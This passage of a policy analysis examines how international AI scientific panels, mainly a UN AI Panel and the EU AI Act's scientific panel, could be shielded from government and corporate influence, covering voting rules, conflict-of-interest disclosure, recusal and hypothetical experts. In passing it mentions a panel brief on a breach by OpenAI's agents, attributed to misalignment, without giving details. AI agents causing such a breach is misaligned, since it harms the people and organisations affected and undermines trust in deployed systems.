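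The two-thirds rule protects the text less well from governments that share an interest. The bloc of developing countries that negotiated over the UN AI Panel has 134 of the UN's 193 members. If the council mirrored the UN's membership, the bloc would have about 28 of the 40 seats, and 27 votes are enough to rewrite a sentence. Its members disagree about much of AI policy and would rarely vote as one, but they might on a passage that affected all of them, such as a comparison of rich and poor countries' safeguards.

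A minority could also use the vote on the whole report to win changes it had no power to make directly. Fourteen states would be too few to amend a sentence, but they could keep the report from reaching two thirds by withholding approval, then offer their votes in exchange for changes. To prevent this, the rules would have to let the experts publish their text if the vote failed.

Any one of the experts could also block a finding, because Morse and colleagues wanted them to agree on the annual report by consensus. If each of 20 experts had a 2% chance of blocking a given finding, at least one would block it about a third of the time. The proposal reduces this risk by asking the committee to include every credible position, which would give an expert who disagreed less reason to insist on a deletion. The committee would still decide which positions were credible.

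The proposal's best protection against government influence may be that smaller working groups would publish their reports as preliminary drafts before the experts combined them into the annual report. Anyone could then compare the scientists' drafts with the text the states approved. Working groups could also publish on urgent subjects without asking the council, so a brief like the one on OpenAI's agents would not have had to wait for a vote.

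The General Assembly created no such council. Governments can still suggest questions, and the panel has said that it "stands ready to take on new tasks" that they set. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the panel will present its next annual report to governments in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at a session a few months later.

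## Rules on declaring and handling conflicts of interest

An expert may have ties to a government that her colleagues and readers don't know about. Conflict-of-interest rules require her to disclose them, usually on a form, so that someone can decide whether they matter. Complete rules specify what she must declare, who reads the form, whether the public can see it, when she must step aside from a discussion (recusal), and what happens if she doesn't comply. These parts depend on each other. For example, if nobody can stop her, an expert can honestly declare shares in an AI company and then write the chapter on that company's models.

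Under the European Commission's definition, an expert has a conflict of interest if people could reasonably think that an interest compromises the expert's ability to act independently and in the public interest, even if no bias is proven. Appearances matter because allegations of conflict or bias may undermine a report however competent the panel was, according to the *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, wrote for its study panels.

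### When treaty-body members must step aside

In June 2012 the chairs of the UN treaty bodies endorsed the Addis Ababa Guidelines, which require every member to be independent and to look independent to a reasonable observer. The guidelines treat ties to a state's executive branch as compromising because they are political. Members should avoid posts that an observer would consider incompatible with their role, and should take no part when their committee examines their own country.

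The chairs had no say over whom states nominated and could only recommend the guidelines, since each committee adopts its own rules. In *Background information on enhancing and strengthening the expertise and independence* (2012), prepared for the meeting, UN staff counted 31 serving diplomats or government officials among 171 members. On the Committee on Migrant Workers, they held eight of the 14 seats. The Geneva Academy's later, higher figure for that committee may use a different definition, but the guidelines clearly didn't stop states from electing officials.

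Just before the meeting, the committees' own rules differed a great deal. The Committee against Torture excluded a member from considering a state's report if she was a national of that state, worked for it or had any other conflict of interest. She also had to stay out of the closed meetings where campaign groups briefed the committee on that state. This protected people who might have feared that she would repeat what they said. The Human Rights Committee let a member sit in while colleagues questioned her own government if she stayed silent.

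The committee on discrimination against women had looser rules. Its members could advise their own governments on reports to the committee, as long as they didn't lead the work or write the report. A member could therefore help her ministry prepare for her colleagues' questions, even if she took no part in the questioning.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a member must step aside. Suppose a committee member is a national of Norland, a hypothetical country, and works for the justice ministry of a neighbouring state. The Committee against Torture would have excluded her from considering either country's report. For individual complaints, the Human Rights Committee automatically excluded a member only from cases against the state for which she was elected. To exclude her from a case against the neighbouring state, someone would have had to argue that her salary gave her a "personal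 interest" in it.

Enforcement is harder because the usual penalty, dismissal, is also what a hostile government would want. The Human Rights Committee's guidelines treat members' protection from removal during their term as part of their independence, but this also protects a member who ignores the rules. The committee on disability rights used a milder method. When there was a dispute over whether a member could take part in a matter involving their own country, the committee settled it without that member, and its decisions on complaints had to show who had withdrawn. At the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, if at least five members found that a colleague's other work was incompatible with her post, the region's governments could remove her by a two-thirds vote.

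Recusal suits a treaty body because it examines one state at a time, so members know when to step aside. An AI panel doesn't review countries one by one. If an expert had to step aside from every finding that affected an AI company in her country, she would miss most of the report, and members from the United States and China might have almost nothing left to work on. An AI panel therefore has to rely more on members disclosing their interests, or on having other members who can challenge them.

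### Who reads the forms

Scientific bodies differ most in how much they tell the public about their experts' interests. At the IPCC, experts disclose their interests in confidence and a standing committee reviews them, according to Tucker and colleagues. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable public database.

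Keeping declarations confidential may make experts more candid, particularly about a spouse's job or a family investment. But readers then can't tell whether the committee found no conflicts or ignored several. Publishing declarations lets rival scientists or journalists notice conflicts that officials missed. It may also put off good candidates who have no conflicts but want to keep their finances private.

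The EU AI Act requires that declarations of interests by members of the EU scientific panel be published. It also bans members from working for an AI provider or taking instructions. Applicants fill in an eight-part form, mostly about the previous five years. They declare jobs and consultancies, seats on decision-making and advisory bodies, research funding, patents, and investments of more than €10,000 in any one company. They must also declare positions they have defended in public and any relevant interests of their spouse, children or parents.

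Commission staff decide whether an interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint her with restrictions, such as excluding her from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. Members must update their forms when their circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss those who don't. The Commission has to publish the forms but asks search engines not to list them, so someone who searches for a member's name probably won't find her form.

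These are the strictest published rules of the three AI panels, but they have the Commission judge applicants' ties to itself. For example, an applicant with a large Commission research grant must declare it, and the Commission then decides whether this dependence is a problem. The secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, also manages conflicts.

The European Commission's regulation covers one such double role. If the Commission hires a member to evaluate an AI model, it must check whether this could affect her independence in a task she is already doing for the panel. If it could, another member takes over that task. It is too early to say how strictly the Commission will apply these rules. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

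### What the UN AI Panel requires

When the UN General Assembly founded the UN AI Panel, it required candidates to give "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" with their nominations and to keep disclosing them once appointed. It did not assign anyone to read these disclosures, specify when a member must step aside, or set a penalty for hiding an interest. It also did not require the disclosures to be published, although it wanted the public to know about the panel's donors.

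The duty to disclose conflicts of interest became stricter but narrower during the negotiations. In the draft of 4 June 2025, the UN General Assembly would only have encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, but these would have included "actual, potential and perceived" ones. The next draft made disclosure compulsory and dropped those adjectives. The final text covers interests that "may affect" impartiality, which arguably includes potential conflicts but not ties that only look like conflicts. In practice, candidates have to decide for themselves whether a government salary is a conflict.

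On its FAQ page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a broader duty to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The page doesn't say who checks the disclosures or what happens as a result. According to a United Nations press release, António Guterres told members at their first meeting that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" would help keep their advice impartial and trusted. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that Ukraine had raised a potential conflict over Russia's nominee. But the founding resolution gave nobody the task of ruling on it.

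At the IPCC, member governments adopt the conflict-of-interest policy in plenary. The UN AI Panel's leaders have to write their own policy, as Oweke explains, which keeps governments from designing rules that suit them. But it also means that at most five members write the rules, must follow them, and apply them to one another.

### Criticism from outside the panel

On 8 July 2026, Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the panel's preliminary report had not shown how its members were independent. The report contained no declarations of members' interests. Their article makes five proposals, three for the panel and two for the UN secretariat and member states.

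Besides a published method, pooled donations and a firewall around the scientific work, they want the panel to state its confidence in each competing position when members disagree. They also want it to release meeting summaries, records of its deliberations, the evidence it receives and its replies to expert feedback. Every member's interests would be public, and a standing conflict-of-interest committee would have rules on recusal and balanced author teams.

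The standing committee would fill the largest gap, because at present an expert could disclose a serious conflict and no one would have a clear duty to act on it. Publishing records of deliberation is riskier, because unless the panel removed the names, a government could check whether its expert had defended it.

Tucker and colleagues also observe that the report gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research agendas of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity. Scientists naturally think their own subject is important, and their laboratories may attract more funding if governments take its risks seriously. This applies to researchers who study biased hiring software as well as to those who study loss of control. Readers could learn about such work from a declaration of professional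 interests, but not whether the panel gave it too much weight.

The critics and their publisher disclosed their own ties. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and her group receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, the site that published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network, which is connected to one of the panel's donors. Readers can judge the argument without knowing about these ties, but they could reasonably object if they learned of them later from someone else.

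Eleven weeks after the article, a journalist accused the panel of conflicts of interest. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed two AI companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. The British outlet Byline Times published the investigation on 25 September, four days after the panel released its brief on the breach by OpenAI's agents. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

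The acknowledgement could refer to anything from a consultancy fee to a grant for a member's university, so it does not by itself show that anyone broke a rule or changed a finding. The brief was also unlikely to please OpenAI's backers, because it drew attention to an embarrassing failure by the company. But a donor can fund both an AI company and research into AI's dangers, so it is hard to guess what the donor would want from such a brief. Published declarations would have let readers check which ties members had already reported.

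In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticised the same brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, listing the panel's "structural opacity" among its problems. They mainly objected that the panel had blamed the model's behaviour more than the company that built and deployed it. The brief does attribute that behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices", in a passage they quote, but most of its discussion concerns alignment and technical controls, so they have a point about emphasis. Experts could have chosen that emphasis out of conviction, without being paid by anyone.

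### Company money and state money

Conflict-of-interest rules tend to be stricter about ties to companies than about ties to governments. Neither the Commission nor the UN excludes people because they work for a national government. The UN lists government among the professional backgrounds represented on its panel, alongside academia and civil society.

One reason is that governments wrote the rules. They argued over their own influence on the UN AI Panel, but by Oweke's account they broadly agreed that it needed protection from large technology companies. They had an obvious interest in restricting companies' influence before their own.

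Treating every public salary as a conflict of interest would also be impractical, because a panel would lose most of the professors in some countries and would have to rely more on people from private universities and companies. Many scientists earn their living from a public salary, whereas a consultancy fee has a payer, an amount and a date, and most experts can do without it.

A public salary can even protect an expert's independence, because a professor with a permanent post at a state university may be harder to dismiss than an employee of a private think tank dependent on one ministry's contracts. The important question is who can end the arrangement, and for what reason. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights used a similar test. Under rules the United Nations compiled in 2012, senior members of a government's executive branch could not serve as judges unless their posts were outside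 the executive's direct control. Applicants to the EU scientific panel must give names and dates, but the form has no question about who could dismiss them or refuse to renew a grant.

### One expert under different rules

Clara, another hypothetical expert from Norland, works for its national AI institute, which the state owns and funds. The research ministry also gives her a grant to study open models and will decide next spring whether to renew it. Her panel is about to assess the risks of releasing open models, and Norland's largest AI company releases such models.

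| Rules | What Clara must do | Who learns about the job and grant |
|---|---|---|
| Committee against Torture, 2012 | Step aside when the committee reviews Norland | Nobody, unless they raise a further conflict |
| IPCC | Disclose her interests in confidence | A standing committee |
| World Health Organization | Disclose her interests before the meeting or report | People who read the disclosures |
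| EU scientific panel | Declare the grant, and probably the job | The Commission, then the public |
| UN AI Panel | Disclose whatever counts as a conflict | No named reader |

The treaty-body rule wouldn't apply to Clara, because her panel isn't reviewing Norland. An IPCC-style committee could ask about the grant and its renewal date, but readers of the report wouldn't know it had asked. Disclosure in the style of the World Health Organization could inform readers, provided the notice mentioned the renewal and not just the name of her institute.

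If Norland belonged to the EU, Clara might have to declare unpaid government work on the EU form but not her salaried job. Applicants must declare paid work for a "legal entity", which the European Commission defines largely in terms of commercial activity and funding. On a strict reading, Clara could leave out her job at a purely state-funded institute. But the question about unpaid posts also covers governmental bodies, so she would have to declare any unpaid seat on Norland's national AI council.

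Other questions narrow that gap. Clara must declare the ministry's grant and any support her institute has received from a body with an interest in AI. A final question covers anything else that people could see as undermining her independence. A careful applicant would mention the salary there, and the Commission might notice it on her CV anyway. If the Commission found a conflict, it could keep her out of the work on open models, but the panel would then lose her advice on the subject she knows best.

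Clara's institute might even make her ineligible. The European Commission (2025) uses a definition of "provider" that includes public authorities and agencies that develop AI. If the institute has released its own language model, Clara may count as a provider's employee. An official who writes Norland's AI policy but develops no AI could still apply, despite much closer ties to the government.

On the UN AI Panel, Clara could decide in good faith that the grant is ordinary academic funding and leave it out. If she disclosed it, the rules would not settle whether she could still draft the passage on open models. A short biography would probably name her institute but give readers no reason to suspect that the ministry was about to decide on her funding. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government", which would probably have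 excluded her. By contrast, her government could have sent her to the Expert Advisory Panel because of her job.

Ben, who gives in to Norland because he hopes to be nominated again, would have even less to declare on these forms. He may have a permanent post at a private university, no grants and no shares. The EU's final question is broad enough to cover his hope of renomination, but he would have to volunteer it, and nobody could show that he had left it out.
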